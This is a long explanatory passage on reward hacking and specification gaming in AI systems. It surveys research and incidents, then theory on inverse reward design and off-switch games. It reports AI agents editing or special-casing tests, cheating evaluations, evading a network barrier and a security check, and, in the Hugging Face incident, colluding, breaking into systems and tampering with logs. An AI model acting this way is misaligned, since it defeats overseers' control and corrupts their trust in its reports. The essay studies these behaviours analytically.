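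The most direct experiment on repeated patching uses Liu and colleagues' simulated legal rules. After each round of training, the researchers turned every successful loophole into a written patch and added it to the model's instructions. A plan that violated any patch then earned no reward. Most runs lasted 10 rounds, but the researchers extended five of the simulations to 100. The best scores usually came early, but new loopholes kept accumulating to the end.

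The later loopholes often scored less and looked more compliant. In simulations of drug patents and credit cards, the model kept the same trick and adapted its plans to the wording of the patches. Liu and colleagues explain that many of the patches, written by a language model, addressed how the trick appeared in the score but didn't change the mechanism behind it. The simulated world also stayed the same, so whatever made the trick profitable was still there. In the coding environments, by contrast, developers could remove what made cheating possible.

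The patent simulation shows that even a correct patch may only lead to the next problem. The first patch limited how often a company could delay a cheaper competitor's drug by 30 months, as the US Congress did in 2003. The next patches restricted payments to competitors for staying out of the market, which the US Supreme Court made subject to antitrust law in 2013. Later patches resembled reforms that Congress has considered but not passed. Real lawmakers needed a similar series of corrections, so the need for more patches doesn't by itself mean that the earlier ones were badly made.

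The model could already find many loopholes without training, and training made it better at finding more after each repair. In one comparison, a model that saw its own growing list of patches and had the same number of attempts, but did not learn from its rewards, rediscovered 43% of the historical loopholes that legislators had closed. The trained model rediscovered 61%. Restraints on the training itself were also tried in three of the simulations. The strongest, which made the model's plans less varied, cut the share of loopholes found from 70% to 57%. A drift penalty made little difference.

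These figures don't give a general rate at which new exploits follow old ones, because Liu and colleagues used simulated law, while the MiMo developers used coding tasks they could inspect and rebuild. Patching may well end eventually in a small environment whose designers control everything in it, but continue indefinitely in a large one where they can only add rules.

### When cheating on tests affects other behaviour

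Developers have reason to take even occasional reward hacks seriously, because the harm can extend beyond a bug left unfixed. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied reward hacking in the kind of training that Anthropic uses for its products. They gave a model hints about possible hacks and trained it on coding tasks where those hacks worked. The model learned to satisfy the tests instead of doing the tasks, and it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. Researchers call this spread **emergent misalignment**.

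Preventing the hacks is one remedy. Another that worked in the Anthropic study, called inoculation prompting, was to change how the training instructions described the hack. If the instructions present a hack as acceptable, a model that uses it is not disobeying them, so training is less likely to make the model more inclined to break rules in general. This method leaves the reward and the loophole unchanged, but is meant to limit what else the model learns from exploiting them.

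*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested a version of inoculation on a small puzzle in which a model has to write an arithmetic expression that gives the right answer, but can also tamper with the file that checks the expression. During training only, the researchers added a line saying that the test would pass perfectly if the model did "this" without errors. Two models, with about 7 and 8 billion parameters, exploited the loophole almost every time while the line was there. When the researchers removed the line for testing, the hacking almost disappeared.

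This is a striking separation between training and use, but the models had clearly learned how to hack. The paper describes the behaviour as conditioned on the prompt, so a user whose request resembled the training line might trigger it again. The experiment also measured only hacking, so a low rate doesn't show that nothing else had changed.

How a developer redescribes the hack seems to matter. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried documents instead of an instruction. Before the reward training, the researchers trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, including a magazine-style essay that opened with OpenAI's circling boat. The model then practised on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so a correct solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing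 the expected answers into the code.

The documents did not protect the model against emergent misalignment. The training may have taught the model to repeat that hacking was fine without changing how it generalised from its own hacking, as the phrase "shallow beliefs" in the paper's title suggests. The researchers ran each version of the experiment four times to allow for differences between training runs. For comparison, they also trained models that did not hack, using a copy of the environment with all the loopholes closed. They could close them all because they had put them there themselves.

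### Corrections that carried over

The best evidence that trained systems can be corrected comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave AI agents ten known failures of language models to fix, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), deception, giving in to disguised harmful requests, and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model. Each test took about 30 minutes of training, and each search for a fix lasted up to 48 hours.

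The agents improved the target behaviour in all ten cases. Each failure was measured on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score a method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which the agents tried to raise. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the three shares multiplied together. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't make up for a neglected benchmark by doing well on the others, just as extra clips couldn't make up for missing water when the town valued its goods by their logarithms.

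Aiming at several benchmarks seems to have been essential, because corrections aimed at only one did little for others. In one test, the agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document it is processing, and saw the score on only one benchmark. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark for the same failure, and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. A larger test with disguised harmful requests gave a similar result. Three teams each improved the benchmark they were aiming at, but the average change on benchmarks they had not seen was close to zero.

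With several benchmarks, the improvement did carry over. For each failure, the researchers hid one benchmark from the agents, and the agents' highest-scoring method beat the original model on it in all ten cases. The researchers then chose a method for further testing, partly by its result on the hidden benchmark. In new conversations that another AI system wrote to provoke the failure, the chosen method beat the original model for almost every failure and conversation length. It also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original.

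This is much better than one would expect if every patch only moved a problem elsewhere. However, the researchers chose secret benchmarks that tested the same mechanism as the ones the agents used, with new content or a new format. They explain that a model may lie because it is under pressure or because somebody instructs it to, and that a repair for one may not work for the other. For reward hacking, the secret test was a set of text-adventure games in which earning points conflicts with acting ethically. These games are a real change of setting from the benchmarks the agents used, but they are still very different from a coding agent with the official fix in its repository.

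The repairs also had side effects. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their check could miss drops as large as about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the failures. The repair for reward hacking lowered the score on school mathematics problems by 10 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, so none is firm evidence of damage on its own, but ten drops out of ten on the same ability are unlikely to be chance.

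Repairing one failure can also worsen another, so the researchers ran a separate test on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. They had Claude Sonnet 5 address all ten failures together, rejecting any solution that made one of them significantly worse. In about 60 hours and with some 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 brought the model's score in the simulated conversations to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This suggests that corrections need not undo one another if someone measures all the relevant failures at once. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, where a model might find new opportunities to cheat.

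A monitor found that the automated researchers had cheated too, in 39 of the 1,601 methods they proposed. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. The human researchers excluded all of these from their reported results. They warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on its score might manipulate the evaluation itself.

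All ten failures already had benchmarks, because people had noticed and studied them in earlier models. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as a separate problem, because an automated researcher can't work on a failure until somebody can measure it. They suggest training a model to predict the failures of the next generation of systems from those of earlier ones. Such forecasts might help with failures that develop gradually from familiar ones. They would probably help less with a method like the electrodes in Bostrom's story, which is of no use to the system until it can carry it out.

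## Telling a language model what is meant

Most people who use a language model never work with the reward that trained it. They type a request, and if they ask for paperclips for the office, a current model will suggest a box or two. Many people have concluded that the stories about brooms and paperclip factories describe a kind of machine that nobody built.

A language model seldom takes a short, ordinary request too literally. But models still do things that their instructions exclude, especially on long or difficult jobs, and often without having misunderstood anything.

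### What Barnett thought GPT-4 had changed

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2023) asked whether MIRI's writers should now think the problem is easier than they once did. One of his examples was an old story by Yudkowsky in which someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a building, and a genie throws her out of it. The person also wanted her unhurt, and wanted many other things that the wish didn't mention.

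Barnett split the difficulty into two tasks. The first is to specify a function that rates outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would, and the second is to get a powerful system to aim for high ratings. By his reading, MIRI's writers had called both tasks hard. He quotes Soares, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". People could describe an outcome to GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, and get a sensible assessment of whether the outcome was good. Barnett expected that a successor that could also handle images would give assessments good enough to serve as the function. He also didn't expect near-future systems to fail badly at filling a cauldron.

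His argument depends partly on GPT-4 having given its verdicts openly. A system might understand human values perfectly but lie about them or stay silent, and then nobody could use its understanding to score anything.

Barnett wrote that around 2015, AI safety theorists commonly pictured a system that would pursue an assigned goal to its logical extreme. Language models instead usually carry out what the user meant. He was restating his main point from a year earlier, because some readers had thought he was accusing MIRI of having expected AI systems to be unable to understand human values. He had not claimed that, or that GPT-4 cared about those values.

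### Knowing what people want and caring about it

MIRI's writers answer that understanding was never the obstacle. Barnett quotes Soares recalling people's argument that an AI could of course read Wikipedia, look at some humans and work out what they value, "but the hard bit is in making it care". Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, admits that he and Yudkowsky did not expect language ability like GPT-4's to arrive before AI could match people in science generally. But he had argued in an earlier essay that a superintelligence would keep pursuing the objective its programmers first gave it, long after it had learned what they should have written. Yudkowsky has since added a note to the story about the mother, which, according to reviews posted under Barnett's essay, presents the story as a point about how much information human values contain. One reviewer finds it implausible that the story wasn't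 also about AI.

Knowing what people want should be treated separately from caring about it. A system that misunderstands what people want will predict their behaviour badly, and training can correct those mistakes. But a system can predict people perfectly while aiming at something else, so more reading would improve its understanding without changing its aim.

Barnett's case is fairly strong as history. Soares and Bensinger both told stories about the difficulty of specifying a goal. Soares ended his list of what Mickey wanted with "and a whole lot more", and Bensinger's superintelligence goes wrong by faithfully pursuing a badly written objective.

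It is less clear how much easier the whole problem has become. Developers already train with reward models, which are a limited version of the function Barnett describes, and optimising hard against them exploits their mistakes. A better reward model would still make some mistakes, though fewer.

Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement from the function, since Yudkowsky, in his own story, asked only for the judgements that "you would make". That standard seems fair for plans a person might have thought of, but few people can reliably judge the strangest plan in a billion.

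### Where an endless goal could come from

An order for a box of paperclips has an obvious stopping point. To behave like the machine in Bostrom's story, a language model would have to get an open-ended goal from somewhere else, and there are several possible sources.

Developers train models for some aims that have no natural stopping point, such as being helpful or keeping users engaged. Human writing is also full of open-ended ambitions, such as getting rich, and a model can learn to play someone who has them. If the model can send emails and spend money, it may matter little to anyone else whether the ambition is real or part of the role. A limited task can also become open-ended if the system can never be certain it has finished, as with the endless recounting of paperclips.

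The main objection is that training favours a goal only if it leads to more reward than simpler habits would. Suppose a model practises on thousands of short tasks, each of which ends when the model submits an answer. A goal that extends beyond the task would bring no extra reward, and any penalty for wasted computation would count against it. Short tasks alone are therefore unlikely to turn a model into a paperclip maximiser. The objection is weaker for tasks that last days, because a developer may be rewarding persistence itself.

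However, a model can do something its user plainly didn't want even without an endless goal. It may have misunderstood the request, or understood it well enough and disregarded it. Or the people who set the task may have given it conflicting instructions, a score that rewards the wrong thing, or no acceptable way to give up. These explanations can overlap, but researchers can partly separate them by asking the model to evaluate its options or by changing one feature of the task at a time.

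*ManagerBench* (2025) asks models to choose between an option that serves an operational goal and one that is less harmful. Many of the models chose harmful options. When the researchers separately asked them to compare the options on a seven-point scale, the models rated the option that served the goal as more harmful, broadly as people did. An inability to recognise harm therefore doesn't explain their choices, although models may recognise harm more easily when asked about it than in the middle of a job.

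### Keeping a level steady

Asking for "a few" sets a target with an upper limit. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can keep to such targets over a long series of decisions. The tests used two small models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in ten runs of 100 steps. At each step a program described the situation, the model replied with a number or a pair of numbers, and the program reported the reward for that reply.

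One task was to harvest potatoes from a stock that regrew more when the model left more in the ground. Another was to eat potatoes to keep a single bodily measure near its target while random disturbances pushed it up and down. A harder version had two independent measures. In the last task, the model divided up to ten units of harvest between two goods at each step. Each good had diminishing returns, so the best policy was to balance them.

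Both models largely succeeded with the single target. When a disturbance pushed the measure too high, they ate nothing and waited for it to come down. An ideal maximiser told only to eat potatoes would have kept eating, so this result supports Barnett's side. The models did less well with the potato stock. GPT-4o mini let it grow to its maximum and then harvested too little, while Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much for the stock to regrow well.

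With two objectives, some runs went badly wrong. Pihlakas and Kuriakose published these among their examples:

| Task | Model | What the model did | Position after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep two measures at 100 | GPT-4o mini | Did well for about 40 steps, then kept raising the second measure | 5 and 227 above target |
| Keep two measures at 100 | GPT-4o mini | Overshot early, then from step 31 mostly increased its doses by five at a time | 3 and 10,978 above target |
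| Balance two goods | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Shifted towards the first good until it collected nothing else | 1,076 and 154 collected |
| Balance two goods, with a hint | GPT-4o mini | Made the same shift, towards the second good, within six steps | 125 and 1,105 collected |
| Balance two goods, with a hint | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Alternated between an even split and a slight preference for the first good | 659 and 571 collected |

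The hint was one sentence telling the model that it was beneficial to balance the total harvest across the two objectives. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a plainer account of the same work, that the hint notably improved performance but did not end the failures. They add that once a model has started to go wrong, it usually doesn't recover.

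Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no overall failure rates. They say the models succeeded to the end in some runs, and in many others behaved sensibly for tens of steps before failing. This is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the task, since a model that had misread its target should miss it from the beginning.

They argue that the failures resemble those of a runaway optimiser, and the final totals do look that way. But in the two-measure task, the reward fell when a measure went too far above its target, and the program reported the reward at every step. GPT-4o mini ended up almost 11,000 above the target because it kept eating when a model maximising that reward would have stopped.

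One of their own hypotheses seems to fit better. A language model predicts how a text will continue, and after dozens of steps the text consists mostly of the model's earlier answers. The model may therefore continue the pattern in those answers instead of following the instructions. After doses of 15, 20, 25 and 30, for example, 35 is a likely continuation. This would also explain why the models seldom recovered, since each bad answer makes the pattern longer.

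Their other suggested causes include a tendency to maximise when uncertain, and training that simply adds up separate rewards, which can favour one-sided results, as in the town's budget. The experiments don't distinguish between these causes. The instructions may also have contributed, because every version told the model to "optimise for the best rewards", which doesn't clearly ask for moderation. Results from two small 2024 models also don't show how often the much stronger models of 2026 would drift in the same way.

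### Tests that no honest program can pass

Disregard for instructions is easier to identify in programming tasks, because a researcher can write tests that honest work will fail. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took problems from two established programming benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written specification. One version changed a single expected answer. Another kept the original test and added a copy with a different expected answer, so that a function might have to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. The instructions gave the specification priority. A program could pass only by violating the specification, so the paper calls the pass rate the cheating rate.

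The models could see and edit the tests, and some changed them despite being told not to. In the version with contradictory tests on large software projects, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, from the Chinese company Alibaba, edited the tests in more than 79% of the cases where they cheated. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including writing programs that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it. This complies with the ban on editing tests but defeats their purpose, so it is an example of the nearest unblocked strategy.

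Zhong and colleagues then varied the wording of the instructions. The loosest version told the model to implement the specification and pass all the tests. A second version left out the demand to pass the tests. The strictest told the model to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw, and not shape its code to get past the tests. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time with either looser wording. With the strictest, o3's rate fell to 33%, and GPT-5's fell from as high as 92% to 1%. The wording made no statistically significant difference to the models' scores on the original problems.

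This is about as good a result as anyone could hope for from a few added sentences. The models needed no new training and lost no measurable ability. But this doesn't show that they had misunderstood the looser instructions. When two tests require different answers to the same question, no reading of the specification satisfies both, and a program that still passes has usually been built to get around the tests. The strict wording gave the models the alternative of stopping and reporting the problem.

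The same approach helped much less on large software projects, where a model has to work with many files. Under strict instructions, GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of the tasks with contradictory tests, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 50%. Looser wording raised these rates only to 66% and 55%. In the version with a single altered answer, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the large-project tasks but on 2.9% of the short problems.

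The set-up was part of the problem, because the models had to keep working for a fixed number of turns, and after each failed submission the program showed them which tests they had failed. It kept prompting them for another attempt even when they had clear instructions to stop. When a model could instead end the task by flagging it for a person to look at, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

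Hiding the tests from the models brought successful cheating close to zero, but it also made the models worse at the original tasks because they could no longer use the tests to find honest mistakes. Letting the models read the tests but not edit them restored their performance. This read-only access worked well at preventing cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing the tests, but less well with models that cheated in other ways.

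### A rule and a warning

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, reported in 2025 that o3 and other models cheated on some of its research tasks, including by interfering with the timer that measured their speed. A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, later repeated one of the tasks with o3. The model was supposed to improve the training of another model, and it cheated in all ten runs. Clarifying in the instructions that o3 must train the model and couldn't copy an existing one didn't help. But when the participant added that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification, o3 cheated in only three of ten runs.

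The numbers are small, but a drop from ten cheating runs to three is hard to attribute to chance. If the warning had made no difference and the thirteen cheating runs had been spread at random across the two groups, they would have included all ten runs without the warning only about once in 650 times.

Clarifying what the task allowed didn't help, but warning o3 of a consequence for breaking the rules did, so o3 probably hadn't been confused about the rules. However, another language model judged the runs and may have missed cheating in some of the seven that appeared honest. The participant called the effect brittle and drew no general principle from it.

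### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol do?

By June 2026, cheating was frequent enough to interfere with measuring what a new model could do. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's researchers give the model more than a hundred programming tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. They count a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids.

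When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its ability then depended mostly on what the researchers did with such runs:

| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
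|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of these treatments measures what the model would have achieved if it had tried to do the tasks as intended. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that finding a loophole is as good as doing the work. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

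METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, which fits the results of Zhong and colleagues. The high rate therefore reflects the test as well as the model. METR was somewhat reassured by how obvious the bad behaviour was, since OpenAI had detected it and shared information about its own incidents. If a future model showed much less of it, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid being caught. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

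### Slack only

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI described several problems with a model that could work on its own for very long periods. The company said it had tested the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model did the main job well, finding a better way to lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which other contestants later used in record-breaking entries.

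They could use it because the model had made it public. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions are to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way past the barrier that was supposed to keep it off the outside network, then followed the contest's instructions.

The people who set the task gave the model two conflicting instructions, so the set-up was partly at fault. A new employee might have made the same mistake about where to post. But the word "only" settled the conflict, and the barrier was a further sign that OpenAI didn't want anything posted outside. The instructions had conflicted just as much for earlier models, but this did no harm because those models were less persistent and gave up on the GitHub submission when they found no way past the barrier.

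OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. This resembles the drift in *BioBlue*, where models also began well, and isn't quite the same as misunderstanding or disregarding an instruction. OpenAI doesn't say that forgetting caused the GitHub post. After OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better, the model followed them for longer.

In another of OpenAI's cases, forgetting is an unlikely explanation. The model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to obtain their private solutions. When a security check blocked it, it worked around the check and told the user so in its comments. It had evidently understood that the check was there to stop it.

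OpenAI suspended access to the model, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that reviews a whole series of actions and can pause the work. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks. These results are encouraging, but they are the company's own assessment of a small set of cases.

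### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running internal evaluations of its models' cybersecurity skills with some of the usual safeguards reduced. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reports that the models communicated through unauthorised channels, gained access to the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI accepts that these actions went against the goals of the tasks it had assigned.

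Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after working at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole evaluation, ExploitGym, within four hours. They then spent days working together to trick the scorer into accepting their cheats, and they also tried to tamper with logs.

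According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the motive investigators reconstructed for the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. At least one agent declined to join because it considered the activity malicious.

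Disregard for what was meant explains this much better than misunderstanding does. An agent that has misread its task has no reason to disguise the result, but these agents worked for days to get a scorer to accept something it was meant to reject. On this account, the agents did not need an endless ambition to develop the dangerous goal of attacking another company. They were trying to earn a score on a limited task, and information about the scorer was useful for that, as wire is for making paperclips.

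The evidence about motives is weakened by coming largely from what the agents wrote, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. The set-up also contributed to the break-in, since OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and the agents could reach one another through shared systems. Better isolation might have prevented the break-in, but it would not have made the agents more inclined to do the task as intended.

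## Treating the written goal as evidence of what is wanted

The agents that broke into Hugging Face pursued a score, regardless of what the people who set it had wanted. A system could instead try to do what those people wanted, and treat the written objective and the circumstances in which they wrote it as evidence of that. Nobody would then have to supply the missing "a few", but the system would have to work out that the people who wrote the objective had probably left something out, and roughly where.

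### Working backwards from a reward

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a procedure. Designers usually choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the particular situations they have in mind. The reward is therefore good evidence of what they want in those situations but poor evidence of what they want elsewhere. The paper compares this to everyday speech. When someone says that some of the apples are red, we infer that not all of them are, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all".

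**Inverse reward design** has four steps:

1. Work out how a system would behave if it pursued the written reward in the setting the author had in mind.
2. List possible true rewards, and calculate how good that behaviour would be under each.
3. Give more probability to the true rewards under which the behaviour would be good, since an author who wanted one of those had reason to write what they wrote.
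4. In a new setting, choose a plan that does well even under the worst of the true rewards that remain likely.

The third step uses this formula:

$$P(w\mid \tilde w,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here *w̃* is the written reward, *M̃* is the setting the author pictured, and *w* is a candidate for the true reward. The vector *φ̃* describes the behaviour from the first step, so *w*·*φ̃* is the value of that behaviour if *w* is true. *P*(*w*) is the candidate's prior probability, and β reflects how good the author is at designing rewards. *Z̃*(*w*) sums the same exponential over every reward the author could have written, so a candidate does not become more probable by rating all of them highly.

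Suppose a designer wrote the reward "one point per clip" while picturing one office drawer and enough wire for 100 clips. The machine starts by assigning equal probability to three things the designer might have wanted. To keep the arithmetic short, let β be 0.1, and let "minus one point per clip" be the only other reward the designer could have written.

| What the author may have wanted | Value of 100 clips | Value of a million clips | Probability given the request |
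|---|---|---|---|
| A point for every clip | 100 | 1,000,000 | 50% |
| A point for each of the first 100 clips, and minus a point for each one after that | 100 | −999,800 | 50% |
| Minus a point for every clip | −100 | −1,000,000 | 0.002% |

The request almost rules out an author who dislikes paperclips. It doesn't separate the other two, because both would have been happy with a full drawer. If somebody now gives the machine enough wire for a million clips, the cautious plan is still to make 100, which is good under both of the likely rewards. (The method plans for the worst reward in a sample from the distribution, so the third candidate would hardly ever count.)

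The written reward is different evidence if its author pictured a factory with wire for a million clips. An author who pictured that factory but wanted only a drawerful would have written something else, because this reward would have led to a terrible result there. Nearly all the probability then goes to the first row, and the machine makes a million clips.

The machine therefore needs information about what the author pictured. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the method, likewise treats the written reward, the alternatives to it and the behaviour it produces as known, and only the true reward as unknown. An engineer can record the tests used to design a reward, but few people who ask for paperclips would think to describe the drawer they pictured.

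### Lavaland

The researchers tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland. A designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She imagines a map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot then has to cross maps that are 5% lava, which Alice never considered and her reward doesn't penalise.

In the simplest version, the robot has a detector for every type of terrain, including lava. Alice could have given lava any score without changing the robot's behaviour on her map, so her reward gives no evidence about lava. The robot's distribution over possible rewards includes some under which lava is terrible, so the robot goes round it. Another version imitates reward hacking. Two sets of sensors agree everywhere on Alice's map, but one reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. The robot heads for a target on which both sets agree.

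In the harder versions, the robot has no lava detector. It receives 50 numbers for each square, and their typical values depend on the terrain. When Alice's reward was a formula fitted directly to those numbers, inverse reward design still kept the robot out of lava more often than taking the reward literally did. When the reward relied on a program that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, both methods did much worse. The program could label lava as a target before the robot checked whether the square was unfamiliar.

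This comes close to solving the problem of the missing qualifier, at least on a small map, because the robot avoided a danger that nobody had named. But it avoids everything unfamiliar, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that it would also avoid a giant pot of gold. They expect the robot will need to ask its designer further questions.

Planning for the worst case also requires a point of comparison, because which outcome counts as zero can change which plan looks safest. The researchers tried several and got the best results with the behaviour that Alice's reward produced on her own map. That suits a test map much like hers, but in a less familiar place the designer faces the same difficulty as in choosing a baseline for an impact measure.

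### When a machine has reason to ask

A machine can keep learning from people while it works, instead of making all its inferences at the start. Russell has proposed this as a new foundation for AI, in the form of an **assistance game**. In the simplest version, a person and a machine both try to satisfy the person's preferences as well as possible, but only the person knows what they are. The machine starts with a probability for each possible set of preferences and revises these probabilities as the person acts. It treats commands, requests and what the person leaves undone as evidence. The person can also act in order to teach the machine, and the machine can take that intention into account.

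Uncertainty matters here only because the machine can still get more evidence. A machine that could never learn more would lose nothing by maximising the average of its candidate rewards.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the simplest case, in which a machine has a plan and three choices. It can go ahead, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for a person to either let it continue or switch it off. Suppose the plan is to make 1,000 clips, which are worth 10 points if the person wants them and −10 if she doesn't. Switching off is worth 0.

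| Machine's probability that she wants the clips | Go ahead | Wait for a person who always decides correctly | Wait for a person who decides wrongly one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

If the machine is 60% sure its plan is good, going ahead scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting scores 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person with the off switch lets a good plan through and stops a bad one. The machine therefore has a positive reason to leave the switch working, since a press is evidence that the plan was bad. MIRI's formulas for a suspend button were meant only to remove the reasons for interfering with it.

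The paper proves that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both a good and a bad result. But the last column shows that the machine gains nothing by waiting at 90%, and does better to ignore her above that. With equal stakes on both sides, it acts alone once it estimates that its own judgement is less likely to be wrong than hers. Acting alone can be right. For example, the paper says a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

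The machine has more reason to consult a person when a mistake would do more harm. If the penalty for unwanted clips were 1,000 points instead of 10, a machine that is 99% sure the clips are wanted would have an expected score of −0.1 from going ahead and 7.9 from consulting the person who errs one time in ten. A small chance of disaster can therefore keep a confident machine asking, provided that it considers that disaster possible.

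A designer can't make the machine safe simply by making it more uncertain. A machine with no idea what anyone wants can't pick out a plan worth proposing. In the paper's simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when the machine had more plans to choose from.

### A sign error

All of this assumes that the true goal is among the machine's hypotheses. In the drawer example, the machine could treat clips beyond the hundredth as a separate item with its own value. If it had been able to score only the total number of clips, the table would have had no second row, and the machine would have concluded that the author wanted a million. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly warn that if the robot in Lavaland described each square only by its amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum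 of the three would match what Alice wanted.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small error can remove the reason to defer. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) An action either gains the person 2 points or loses her 50, with equal probability, and only she knows which. A safe alternative is worth 1. One machine in ten has a sign error, so it counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. That machine rates the risky action above the safe one in both cases, so it has no reason to follow her advice. The loss of 50 happens in one game out of twenty and averages 2.5 points per game, which is more than the 2 points the best game can earn.

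Giving her a shutdown command doesn't help if the machine still decides whether to obey, but writing obedience directly into the program does. She can then order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which earns 0.9 on average. But if a faulty machine can bypass the point where the command takes effect, it may do so, and the losses return. Carey therefore prefers shutdown mechanisms that depend on one small, carefully checked piece of software over those that need the machine's whole model of human preferences to be right.

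Designers could respond by giving the machine so many hypotheses that the truth must be among them. Carey objects that no computer can reason about every possible world and set of values, so designers will have to use approximations, which can contain errors. He chose the one-in-ten figure in his example, which shows that deference can fail in this way but not how often a real design would contain such an error.

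The machine's model of the person can also be wrong. Russell points out that a chess player who makes a losing move doesn't want to lose, so a machine has to allow for people's mistakes before it can learn from what they do. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) (CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley) describes a writer who spent the day writing and rewriting an article while cursing the keyboard, and who presumably didn't do any of this for its own sake. Russell adds that people's preferences change, and that a machine might gradually mould them to be easier to satisfy.

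### Once the machine has learned enough

Yudkowsky and others at MIRI have a more basic objection, which applies even if the machine reasons without error. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a machine defers only because people know something it doesn't, so it can do better still by learning what they know and then acting without them.

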